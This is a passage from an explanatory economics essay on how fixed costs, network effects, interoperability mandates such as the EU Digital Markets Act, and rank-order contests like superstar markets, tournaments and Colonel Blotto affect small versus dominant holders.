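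The world's total wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so a $20 billion chip factory costs about 0.004% of it. A group with 1% of the world's wealth, like the groups in Christiano's argument, would have $5 trillion, enough to pay for 250 such factories. A person with $1 billion could pay for only a twentieth of one. Fixed costs in manufacturing are a serious obstacle for individuals, most firms and small countries, but much less of an obstacle for a united group with 1% of the world's wealth.

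The share of wealth a holder needs to pay for a large project can change over time. An advanced chip factory cost about $2 billion around 2000 and costs roughly ten times as much now, while the dollar value of the world's annual output has risen less than fourfold. A holder therefore needs nearly three times as large a share of world output to pay for a factory now as in 2000.

Thresholds also add up for a holder that cannot rely on buying from others. A country with 1% of the world's output could probably afford any one of a chip factory, an aircraft industry, or its own satellites and rockets. But if its rivals refused to sell it any of these, it might have to build all of them at once, each on a scale meant for a much larger market.

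## Why can a minority not copy the strategy of a dominant network?

A small holder that raises enough money for a factory can make the same goods as a large one. Money helps less with a telephone network, because people join to reach others who are already on it. A small telephone company can install the same equipment as a large one, charge the same prices, and still offer a much less useful service. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

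### Direct and indirect network effects

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of this rise. The effect is direct when users gain from connecting with one another, as with telephones. It is indirect when more users attract something else that each of them wants. For example, developers write more programs for a type of computer that more people own. Repair services can have the same effect. Foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars partly because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

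Suppose a service is worth *q* + 0.01*n* to each user, where *q* is its quality and *n* is its number of users. If one service has 900 users and another has 100, network size adds 9 to the value of the larger service and 1 to the value of the smaller. The smaller service's quality must therefore be 8 higher for the two to be worth the same to each user.

If both services have a quality of 5, the larger is worth 14 to each of its 900 users and the smaller is worth 6 to each of its 100. Suppose the larger service adds a feature that raises its quality by 1, and the smaller copies it. The larger is still worth 8 more to each user. Developing the feature may have cost both companies the same, but it is worth 900 in total to the larger service's users and only 100 to the smaller's.

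People often have to choose a product before they know how many others will. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer without other users, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects, and *v*(*y*) is the benefit from a network of that size. They consider only outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be correct, and there are often several. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate, but several identical firms can also share the market equally if buyers expect that.

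Network effects differ from fixed costs, which limit how many firms a market can support regardless of what anyone believes. In the model, any number of firms can share the market if buyers expect them to. A small network's disadvantage therefore comes partly from people's belief that it will stay small.

### Critical mass and tipping

Suppose the smaller service in the example improves until its quality is 2 higher than its rival's. With 100 of the 1,000 users, it still offers 6 less than its rival, so its users have a reason to leave. With 400 users, it offers 4 from its network and 2 from its better quality, matching the 6 its rival offers with 600. Below 400 it loses users, and above 400 it gains them until everyone has joined. Economists call this threshold the critical mass, and say a market "tips" when one network takes users from the others in this way.

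Everyone would gain if all 1,000 people used the better service, but nobody gains by moving alone. A group of 300 could move together and bring the service to critical mass, but their benefit from quality and size would fall from 9 to 6 until others followed.

The better service could pay people to move. The first person would want about 6 and later ones less, so bringing in 300 people would cost about 900. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. Paying people to move might be one way to do this, since an owner who expects to profit from the whole market later can afford to lose money on the first users. But a small holder may not have 900 to spend, and the dominant network can pay its own users to stay.

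### Arthur's model of chance and lock-in

Small early differences can decide which network reaches critical mass. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this with two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

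Suppose everyone values their favourite at 2 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everyone after them. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. One of these is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can predict which. Arthur calls the result lock-in.

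Without network effects, everyone would choose their favourite technology, and each technology's market share would match the share of people who prefer it. Lock-in prevents this proportional influence. If only 40% of people prefer B, it would win only about once in 5,000 times, according to the general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. If each earlier adopter added 1 instead of 0.1 to a technology's value, a lead of three adopters would be enough to win, and luck would matter more. B would then win about 23% of the time, which is closer to 40%, but the minority would still get either the whole market or none of it.

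Strong preferences can partly make up for this. Suppose the two groups are equal in size again, but people who prefer B value it at 6 more than A. They will keep choosing B until A is more than 60 ahead, while the others will still choose B once it is more than 20 ahead. A then wins only about a quarter of the time.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, considers government subsidies for the losing technology. After lock-in, a small subsidy has no effect, and one large enough to work could drive out the winner instead. However, both technologies may survive if the benefits of further adoption run out.

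Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun based its launch of the Java programming language on these ideas. A small holder can try to get an early lead in a new market, where no network is large yet, but it can't do this once a market has tipped.

### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous supposed example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Competitors soon sold machines that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had a keyboard whose ten middle-row letters can spell more than 70% of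 English words.

QWERTY still became the standard in the 1890s. David begins his explanation with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they switched to the layout typists knew.

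David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. In these experiments, the gain in efficiency paid for retraining a group of typists within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. The main Navy study compared 14 typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard with 18 who received extra training on QWERTY, and its report leaves unclear whether the comparison was fair. Dvorak himself was the Navy's chief expert on such studies. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on the history of the design, calls the experiments biased at best and possibly fabricated. In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a better-controlled study for the US government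 and found no good case for switching to Dvorak.

Others have challenged the idea that QWERTY was a mistake. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no examples of people staying with an inferior product. Laboratory markets are small, though, so their members may find it much easier to switch together than millions of typists would.

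Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case about keyboards, since David relied on a poor experiment. But their dispute with David was about whether the market chose the best standard for typists in general. Even when the market chooses the best standard for most people, lock-in can leave a minority without the one it prefers. A typist who preferred the Dvorak keyboard would have had trouble finding an office that used it, whichever keyboard was better on average.

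### How value grows with the number of users

The service worth *q* + 0.01*n* to each user follows Metcalfe's law. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n*−1)/2 possible pairs, so if every pair is equally valuable, the network's total value grows roughly with *n*².

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, consider this a large overestimate, because people value some connections much more than others. They suggest *n* log *n* instead. This could arise if a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. Each user then gets a value of about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows like the logarithm of *n*, so the total for all *n* users grows like *n* log *n*.

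The choice of formula matters a lot to a small network. The table compares networks of 900 and 100 users, assuming equal quality.

| Total value grows with | Value per user in the larger network, compared with the smaller | Smaller network's share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | the same | 10% |
| *n* log *n* | 1.5 times | 7.0% |
| *n*² | 9 times | 1.2% |
| *n*³ | 81 times | 0.14% |

Under *n* log *n*, the smaller network does even better when both networks are huge. With 100 million users against 900 million, it has 9.0% of the total value, close to its 10% share of users. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives a similar example, in which merging two networks of 1,048,576 members each would increase their total value by only 5%, compared with 100% under Metcalfe's law.

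Odlyzko, Tilly and Bob Briscoe also used history to argue against Metcalfe's law. If the law were true, two networks would gain equally from connecting, whatever their sizes, so it would make no sense for large networks to refuse, as many have. Van Hove (2014) replied that the members of the two networks can still gain unequally. In the example, connecting adds 900 to the value of each network, which is 9 for every member of the smaller one but only 1 for every member of the larger. The larger network also loses its advantage in attracting new users. Such refusals are therefore weak evidence against the law.

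Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, wrote that nobody had tested the law numerically and that it applied mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, later fitted it to data from Facebook and Tencent. With more years of data, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent data fit a cube law better than Metcalfe's law*, found that *n*³ fitted better than the law's *n*².

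These studies use revenue to measure value and follow each company as it grows. But a company's revenue may also rise because it gets better at selling advertisements or offers more to its users. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, raised the second possibility in response to the first study. The cube law makes the problem more obvious, because it implies that each user gets four times as much value when the number of users doubles, which is hard to believe if nothing else has changed. A better test would compare networks of different sizes that offer similar services at the same time. Until someone does this, *n* log *n* seems more plausible than *n*² for very large networks, because few people care equally about every stranger on them.

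### Local networks and congestion

If people mainly want to reach a few others, the size of the whole network may hardly matter. Fifty friends who talk only to each other can all move to a tiny network and lose nothing. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, notes that a railway similarly benefits from using the same track gauge (the distance between the rails) as the railways it connects with. Spain and Portugal could therefore build a railway system with a wider gauge than France's, and the main disadvantage was at the French border.

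Large networks can also become crowded. In the blog post *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, Brad (2006), a referee of Odlyzko and Tilly's later article, argues that large networks break down, and gives mailing lists as an example. Suppose crowding reduces each user's benefit by (*n*/400)² in the earlier example. Each user of the larger service then loses about 5.1, and each user of the smaller loses 0.06. The smaller service now needs a quality advantage of only 3, instead of 8, to match the larger one.

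Facebook's victory over Myspace shows how a new network can use local effects. Myspace was the dominant American social network in the mid-2000s. Facebook started at Harvard in 2004, spread from one university to another, and opened to the general public only in 2006. Students whose classmates were on Facebook had little reason to care about the millions of strangers on Myspace, so Facebook needed a critical mass on only one campus at a time. It overtook Myspace in the United States in 2009. News Corporation bought Myspace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold Myspace for about $35 million in 2011.

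A minority can copy this strategy if its members live, study or work together, but the strategy is much less useful to a minority of the same size whose members are scattered among people who use something else.

### Data from users

Users can also make a service better for each other through the data they provide. For example, a search engine can use people's clicks to improve its results. Economists call this a data network effect. AI assistants may have one too, if their developers use conversations and ratings to improve them. Direct network effects are probably weaker for assistants than for social networks, because most people gain nothing immediately when a stranger starts using the same assistant.

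The advantage of having more data often shrinks as the amount grows. Suppose a developer wants to know what fraction of users prefer one style of answer to another, and opinion is evenly divided. With 100 randomly chosen ratings, the typical error is 5 percentage points, and with 900 it is 1.7. With 1 million ratings, the error is only 0.05 points, so a rival with 9 million has almost no advantage on this question. The rival's advantage is much larger on rare questions. If one conversation in a million concerns a particular disease, a developer with 1 million conversations can expect one example, and a rival with 9 million can expect nine.

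An assistant that remembers a user's past conversations may also be hard to leave. But this depends on the user's own history, not on how many other people use the assistant, so a small service can keep its users in the same way.

### Two kinds of minority

Katz and Shapiro assume that buyers see two networks of equal size as perfect substitutes, so these buyers lose nothing by joining whichever network wins. If the winner in the earlier example has a quality of 5 and all 1,000 people join, everyone gets 15, including the 100 who used to belong to the smaller network and who lose only their say over its rules.

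Taylor's Theorem 1 formalizes a minority's problem. In the theorem, the majority could exclude outsiders by keeping its winning number secret. But people who want more users for their network advertise their choice, so outsiders who don't mind which network they use can join.

Now suppose the 100 people want a different standard that is worth 4 more to them than the majority's, such as their own language or stricter privacy rules. If they keep it, they get 5 for quality, 4 for their preference and 1 for the size of their network, a total of 10. They do better by joining the majority, which gives them 15, but they would have got 19 if everyone had used their standard. They bear the whole loss of 4, since the majority gives up nothing.

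If the minority's members find their own standard worth 12 more to them, they will keep it and get 18. Each member of the majority then loses only 1, because its network has 900 users instead of 1,000, while each member of the minority loses the 9 it would have gained from sharing a network with everyone else. The minority's refusal to join is therefore a weak bargaining threat.

A holder that only wants to accumulate flexible influence usually doesn't mind which network wins. It can advertise on the largest social network or sell programs for the most popular type of computer, just as its rivals do. But it depends on rules that others make, and an owner who raises fees or bans the holder's products can take away much of what it gained by joining.

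## Do interoperability, data portability and multihoming weaken dominant networks?

A small email provider can offer nearly the same service as a large one, because its customers can write to anyone who has an email address. This is interoperability, which lets users of one service deal with users or functions of another. All suppliers then share one network, so people who join a small supplier lose no contacts. Data portability, a user's ability to take their data from one service to another, makes it easier to leave. Multihoming, the use of several competing services at the same time, removes the need to choose between them.

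### What each remedy changes

In the earlier example, two services of equal quality have 900 and 100 users, and each person a user can reach adds 0.01 to the value of the service for that user. If the services connect fully, every user can reach the whole network of 1,000, which makes either service worth 10 to each user. The smaller service no longer needs better quality to compete. Its share of the total network value rises from 1.2% to 10%, the same as its share of users.

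Connections between services often work less well than connections within one. For example, two messaging apps may exchange text but not video calls. The table shows what happens if a contact on the other service is worth less than one on the same service.

| Value of a contact on the other service | Network value per user, larger service | Network value per user, smaller service | Extra quality the smaller service needs | Smaller service's share of network value |
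|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1.2% |
| Half | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 6.0% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 9.3% |
| Full | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10% |

Even a partial connection can help a good newcomer. Without a connection, a service whose quality is 2 higher than its rival's needs 400 of the 1,000 users to reach critical mass. It needs 300 if contacts on the other service are worth half as much to users as contacts on their own, and only 100 if they are worth three-quarters as much.

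Interoperability can also help a minority that wants its own standard. In the earlier example, 100 people gave up a standard worth 4 more to them because they got 15 by joining the majority and only 10 on their own. If the two services connect fully, those 100 people can keep their standard and get 19, and the majority loses nothing. This works well for a preference about an app's design but less well for stricter privacy rules, because the majority's service still handles every message sent to its own users.

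Data portability does much less to weaken network effects. If a user would give up 3 to avoid the time and trouble of moving ten years of photographs, portability can remove that burden, but the smaller service is still worth 8 less to the user because their friends are not on it. Portability also makes it easier for the smaller service's users to leave. It helps a small supplier most when people stay with a large one because of their own history there, as they might with an AI assistant that remembers past conversations.

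With multihoming, a user of the smaller service who also joins the larger one gains 9, while a user of the larger service who also joins the smaller one gains only 1. If a second account takes 2 in time and trouble, the 100 users of the smaller service will open one and the 900 users of the larger service will not. The smaller service keeps users it might have lost, but the 900 can now reach all of them on the larger one, so the smaller service has to attract new users with better features. Messaging apps are free and easy to install, which makes it easier to use several. *Interoperability in Digital Markets* (Bourreau and Krämer, 2023) cites a survey that found that 73% of people who use messaging services in Germany use more than one.

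### Why large networks refuse to connect

The owner of the larger service can charge up to 8 more than its rival before users have a reason to leave. If it connected to the rival, it could lose as much as 7,200 in revenue, while its own users would gain only 900. It would therefore refuse to connect, even though all users together would gain 1,800.

Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (2000), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, applied similar reasoning to backbones, the large networks that carry traffic between smaller ones. If a connection gets worse, the customers of a dominant backbone lose good access to fewer people than its rivals' customers do, so the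 dominant backbone may prefer a poor connection. It can also degrade its connection with one rival at a time and keep good connections with the others.

Firms have more reason to connect their networks voluntarily when they are similar in size or don't compete directly. IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020) compares connecting to an agreement to share the market, since network size no longer gives any firm an advantage. A small network has little to offer a dominant one in return for a connection, so it usually needs a government to require it.

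### Telephones and banks

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the US telephone business, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. The Bell companies refused to connect with most of their direct competitors, so some shops and offices paid for two telephones. The independents could grow anyway because most calls were local, and many of them started in towns that Bell had neglected. In 1913, under pressure from the US government, Bell's parent company AT&T agreed to let independents use its long-distance lines.

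A duty to connect does not always remove the advantage of a large network. Bourreau and Krämer cite Michał Grajek's study of mobile telephones in Poland, which found that people still valued the size of their own operator's network even though operators had to connect with each other. Price is one likely reason. If calls within a network are cheaper than calls to other networks, callers save money by joining the operator most of their friends use.

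Phone-number portability has lowered prices in several markets. Before May 1993, an American business that changed the supplier of its toll-free service had to give up its number. Brian Viard found that, as portability arrived, AT&T cut its margins on business contracts that included toll-free service. Minjung Park estimated that mobile-number portability, which began in the United States in 2003, lowered prices by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Both studies rely on changes over time in a fast-moving industry, so other causes may explain part of the fall. Seán Lyons compared countries and found more switching and lower prices where operators transferred numbers quickly, but not where they did so slowly.

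Small firms do not necessarily gain market share when prices fall. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) argued that when operators charge less for calls within their own networks, mobile-number portability can make a market more concentrated because it makes it easier for customers to move to the largest network. They found support for this in data from Hong Kong.

Open banking applies portability to financial data. Since 2018, the largest British banks have had to let customers share their account data with other companies, and more than 10 million people and businesses were doing so by 2024. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina et al.) counted 49 countries with open-banking policies and found that investment in financial technology companies rose after governments adopted them. In Britain, the policy also helped small businesses borrow from new lenders. App-based banks increased their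 share of British personal current accounts from about 1% in 2018 to 8% in 2021, but this is weak evidence of open banking's effect, since many people joined because they liked the apps and kept their old bank accounts.

Telephone operators and banks were already connected to their competitors when portability arrived, so customers who switched could still call or pay everyone. The results suggest that portability works well alongside interoperability, but they are weak evidence of what portability alone would do for a small social network.

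### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act places special duties on gatekeepers, companies whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and their customers. The main duties have applied since March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), they cover seven companies and 23 of their services.

Article 7 requires gatekeepers to connect their messaging services with those of competitors that ask. They must start with messages between two people, add group chats within two years of designation, and add voice and video calls within four. So far, the duty applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

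Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) lists two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, as the first partners. The Commission says both launched in November 2025, but Meta (2026) describes only BirdyChat as fully launched and Haiket as still in advanced beta testing. Group chats are now available too. Several established messaging services have expressed interest, but none has connected yet. The Commission does not report how many people use third-party chats and considers it too soon to judge their effect.

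Uptake is probably very low, because people on both sides have to do something before they can talk. Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, a review on a Swiss retailer's website, points out that WhatsApp switches third-party chats off by default. Anyone a BirdyChat user wants to reach must first find the setting and turn it on. If only 5% of the 900 users in the earlier example did this, full interoperability would add 0.45 instead of 9 to the smaller service's value for each user. Small obstacles like this can deter many people. When Apple simplified the steps for installing outside app stores on iPhones, one developer reported that the share of people who gave up partway fell from 65% to 25%.

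Gatekeepers object that connecting with rival services threatens security. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, and Meta requires partners to protect messages too. But encryption cannot stop the recipient's app from storing messages carelessly or collecting data about who writes to whom. Signal and Threema, messaging services that compete on privacy, have raised similar concerns about connecting with WhatsApp. The objection therefore has some merit, though gatekeepers can also use it as an excuse. Meta publishes the technical conditions that partners must meet, which gives the largest firm considerable control over the standard its rivals use. A regulator needs enough expertise to judge whether those conditions are necessary for security or merely obstruct rivals.

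Interoperability may also slow innovation. Bourreau and Krämer note that WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption almost overnight in 2016 and could not have done so as quickly if it had needed to keep its connections with rivals working. *Mandated interoperability in digital markets*, published by the British regulator Ofcom, warns that a mandate could entrench immature technology. Article 7 reduces this problem by covering only basic functions. Companies can still experiment with the rest, but the dominant network keeps more of its advantage when more functions are left out.

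Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data free of charge, continuously and in real time. The Commission reports that thousands of people download their data with the new tools and that around 40 outside companies have connected to them. Those thousands are a tiny fraction of gatekeepers' users, since a service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify under the Act. Apple and Google are also developing a simpler way to move messages, photographs and passwords between iPhones and Android phones.

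In April 2026, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. The Commission decided it was too early to extend Article 7 to social networks, partly because a study had found limited demand for connecting them. *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, predicts that this extension would have little effect on competition. Social networks differ so much that they could connect only some features, and the largest would keep most of its advantage.

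### When a connection discourages multihoming

Bourreau and Krämer argue that partial interoperability can even protect a dominant network. Suppose that reaching the smaller service's 100 users is worth 1 to each of the larger network's 900 users, and that the time and trouble of a second account takes away 0.7. Without interoperability, the 900 join the smaller service as well. If a connection between the services already gives them half of that value, joining adds only 0.5, so they don't. The smaller service gains the connection but loses 900 users who might later have made it their main service.

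Their model follows a market over many periods. A newcomer offers better quality, but most people start on the established service, and new users choose the established service whenever they have equally good reasons to expect either to win. If no one uses both services in the first period, whichever wins that period keeps the market for good. If some people use both, the newcomer can lose at first and still grow through those users until it takes over.

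Interoperability can greatly reduce multihoming. In the paper's numerical example, 90% of people start on the established service alone, and the cost of using both is 0.1. If new users who pick only one service all pick the newcomer, the paper's formula implies that 89% of new users choose both when the services do not connect. This share falls to 78% if the connection is half as good as the established service's own, to 44% if it is 80% as good, and to zero at 90%. Losing these users does not harm a newcomer that is already winning, but it can cause one that is not to fail, because such a newcomer can grow only through people who use both.

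Partial interoperability does the most harm when the newcomer is moderately better and close to critical mass. It often makes no difference when the newcomer is only slightly better or much better, and it helps when the connection is nearly perfect or multihoming is expensive. These results assume that network effects outweigh people's preferences between services. If they don't, several services can survive without multihoming. The paper does not test the model on a market where regulators introduced interoperability, and the slow start of third-party chats on WhatsApp provides almost no evidence either way.

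Bourreau, Krämer and Buiten's earlier report, *Interoperability in Digital Markets* (2022), received support or input from Apple and Meta, which oppose some of these duties, but also from two telecoms regulators. This is a reason to check the assumptions carefully, but the argument about multihoming does not depend on who paid for it.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Network Effects and Interoperability* also argues that people's willingness to use several services weakens the case for mandates, and points to the rise of TikTok and Discord. TikTok grew without any connection to Facebook, but it reportedly spent about $1 billion on advertising in 2018 alone. Its success shows that a well-funded newcomer can overcome a dominant network, but not that a small one can.

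### AI assistants on Android

Article 6(7) concerns a different kind of interoperability, in which outside products can use the functions of an operating system or virtual assistant. An AI assistant is much more useful if it can respond to a spoken wake word or carry out tasks in other apps. If only the operating system owner's assistant can do these things, rivals cannot match it by building a better model.

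Companies can ask gatekeepers for access to particular functions, but this has worked unevenly. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22 requests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solution for any of them.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision on how Google must open Android to competing AI services. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including wake words, access to what is on the screen, and the ability to operate other apps in the background. Google currently reserves many of these features almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. Around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. Google must provide access free of charge by 1 August 2027, but has an extra year to let several assistants listen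 for their wake words at once. When Google adds new functions to these features for its own services, it must offer them to rivals at the same time.

For five sensitive features, Google may admit only services that meet privacy and security standards. It will certify them together with independent third parties. It must decide within four weeks and may not add commercial conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that letting Google run certification gives it back discretion that an earlier draft had removed. The objection has some force, since Google will help judge its own competitors, but unrestricted access would let a malicious app read messages or place orders. How strictly the outside certifiers and the Commission supervise Google will matter more than which features are on the list.

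The remedy is also slow. Rivals will have waited almost three and a half years after Google's duties began, and Bourreau and Krämer (2022) predicted that such measures would take years rather than months. Alphabet brought a court action against the Commission on 28 September 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The think tank Bruegel (2026) nevertheless supports early action on AI services, because European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to remedy Google's monopoly in search, largely without success.

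Restoring access can be much faster than creating it. After Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, the European Commission (2026) ordered it to restore the free access they had before 15 October 2025, pending the outcome of an investigation. Meta had five working days to comply, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. The Commission issued the order under competition law, not the Digital Markets Act.

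### Advantages that remain

Email is the best guide to what full interoperability can achieve. The Commission decided not to treat Gmail and Outlook.com as gatekeeper services, despite their size, because email uses open standards and neither service is an important gateway for businesses to reach people. Both are still far larger than most competitors, because a common network removes only one advantage of size.

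Even with interoperability, a large service has the advantage of spreading its fixed costs over more users. A large AI company can still spend more on computing power than a small one after both gain the same access to Android. It can also pay phone makers to preinstall its assistant, which the Android decision still allows. Advertising, a familiar name and the ability to survive years of losses also help.

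An interoperability mandate also has to last. Bourreau and Krämer point out that if most people still see the dominant service as the natural choice, the market may tip back to it once a regulator lifts the mandate. A small network that relies on the mandate depends less on a larger rival but more on a government.

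## What is left for small holders when payoffs go by rank?

Interoperability lets people choose any supplier without losing their contacts, but they may still all choose the same one. Someone who can play any song for the same price has little reason to settle for a slightly worse one. In a patent race or an election for a single seat, the winner takes the whole prize, however narrow the margin. Economists use the term rank-order payoff for a reward that depends on a competitor's position and not on the margin.

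### Superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can become large differences in income. For this to happen, buyers must see more of something worse as a poor substitute for something better. A patient, for example, would not accept two mediocre surgeons in place of one good one. A seller must also be able to serve many buyers at little extra cost, as a singer can with recordings.

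Suppose 1,000 listeners all slightly prefer one singer to another, and each will pay 10 for one concert or one record. If the singers only perform live, in 500-seat halls, each sells every ticket and earns 5,000. If they sell records, the preferred singer can supply everyone and earn 10,000, while the other earns nothing. The gap is rarely this large, because tastes differ and the less popular singer can cut prices.

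Economists disagree about whether stars need to be more talented than other artists. According to *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), Rosen believed that stars are more talented, but that their success exceeds other artists' by far more than their talent does. Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that people benefit from listening to the same artists as others because it gives them something to talk about. Because of this network effect, one of several equally talented singers can become a star.

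Income from music is very unequal. In *Rockonomics* (2019), the economist Alan Krueger reported that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. The data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023. About 86% of them had 1,000 plays or fewer that year, and a quarter had none. Amateurs probably uploaded many of the rarely played tracks, so the figures overstate how often serious musicians fail.

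A superstar market does not necessarily favour large holders. A singer with little money can become a star by being slightly better than everyone else, and does not need a factory to supply a million listeners. Large holders have an advantage where money buys quality, as it does in films and software, or where it buys attention.

### Tournaments

In Rosen's model, buyers determine how much more the best seller earns, whereas in a tournament an organiser sets the prizes in advance. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) uses tournaments to explain executive pay. A vice-president's pay may triple on the day they become president of a company, although their skills cannot have grown that much in a day. The president's salary makes sense as a prize, because it encourages everyone who might win it to work harder.

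In their model, two workers each produce

*q* = *μ* + *ε*

where *μ* is the worker's investment in skill and *ε* is luck. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize. The workers are equally able, so in equilibrium they invest the same amount and each has an even chance of winning. Competition between employers also makes the average prize equal to the average value of what a worker produces. Paying by rank therefore makes the workers' incomes less equal without reducing what either can expect.

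Luck affects the odds much more when competitors are unequal. Suppose two competitors invest 60 and 40, and each one's luck follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 5, the smaller investor wins only about 0.2% of the time. This rises to 8% with a standard deviation of 10, 39% with 50, and 44% with 100. If luck varies enough, a small competitor can win more often than its 40% share of the investment.

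### One auction, one lottery or many contests

Suppose two holders have budgets of 60 and 40 that they can spend only on competing with each other for one prize. The higher bid always wins, and the loser doesn't get its bid back, so economists call this an all-pay auction. The larger holder can bid 41 and take the prize, which leaves the smaller holder with nothing. The same would be true with budgets of 51 and 49.

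The smaller holder does better in a lottery. If each unit of money buys one ticket, the holder with 40 of the 100 units has a 40% chance of winning. This is the share formula with an exponent of 1, except that the shares are chances of winning the whole prize. Economists often call this kind of lottery a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used such lotteries to study how people compete for political favours.

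The holders might instead divide their budgets among many separate contests, each won by the higher bid. This is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders distribute their troops over several battlefields without knowing the other's plan. The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced it in 1921 for equal armies, and Brian Roberson published a general solution for unequal ones in 2006. As Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, restate the result, if the weaker side has *X*ₐ and the stronger has *X*ᵦ, then with enough contests the weaker side wins on average

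*X*ₐ / (2*X*ᵦ)

of them. With 40 against 60, that is 40/120, or 33%.

| Rule | 40 against 60 | 10 against 90 | 1 against 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize, higher bid wins | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One prize, lottery | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Many contests, higher bid wins each | 33% | 5.6% | 0.51% |

Although the higher bid wins every contest in the Blotto game, the weaker side never loses more than half of its proportional share if there are enough contests. A holder with 40% of the total loses a sixth of its proportional share. A holder with 1% loses just under half, which is much less than it would lose under the share formula with an exponent of 2.

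### How the weaker side wins some contests

The weaker side wins some contests by giving up on others. Suppose the two sides have budgets of 60 and 40 to spend on twelve contests. In equilibrium, the stronger side's bid in each contest is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, so its bids average 5 and use up its 60. The weaker side bids nothing in about four contests, chosen at random, and bids in the other eight just as its rival does. Those eight bids also average 5 and use up its 40. It has an even chance in each of the eight, so it wins about four of the twelve.

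The stronger side cannot prevent this by moving money to the contests its rival has chosen, because it doesn't know which they are. If it did know, it could bid slightly more than its rival in every contest and win them all for little more than 40. The stronger side needs secrecy too, because if it bids 5 in every contest and its rival finds out, the rival can bid slightly more than 5 in seven of them and win a majority. If Taylor is right that small groups can probably spy on large ones more easily than the reverse, that would help small holders here.

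A very small holder needs many contests. According to Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to the original solution, the weaker side's share when there are fewer of them is

2/*n* − 2*X*ᵦ/(*n*²*X*ₐ)

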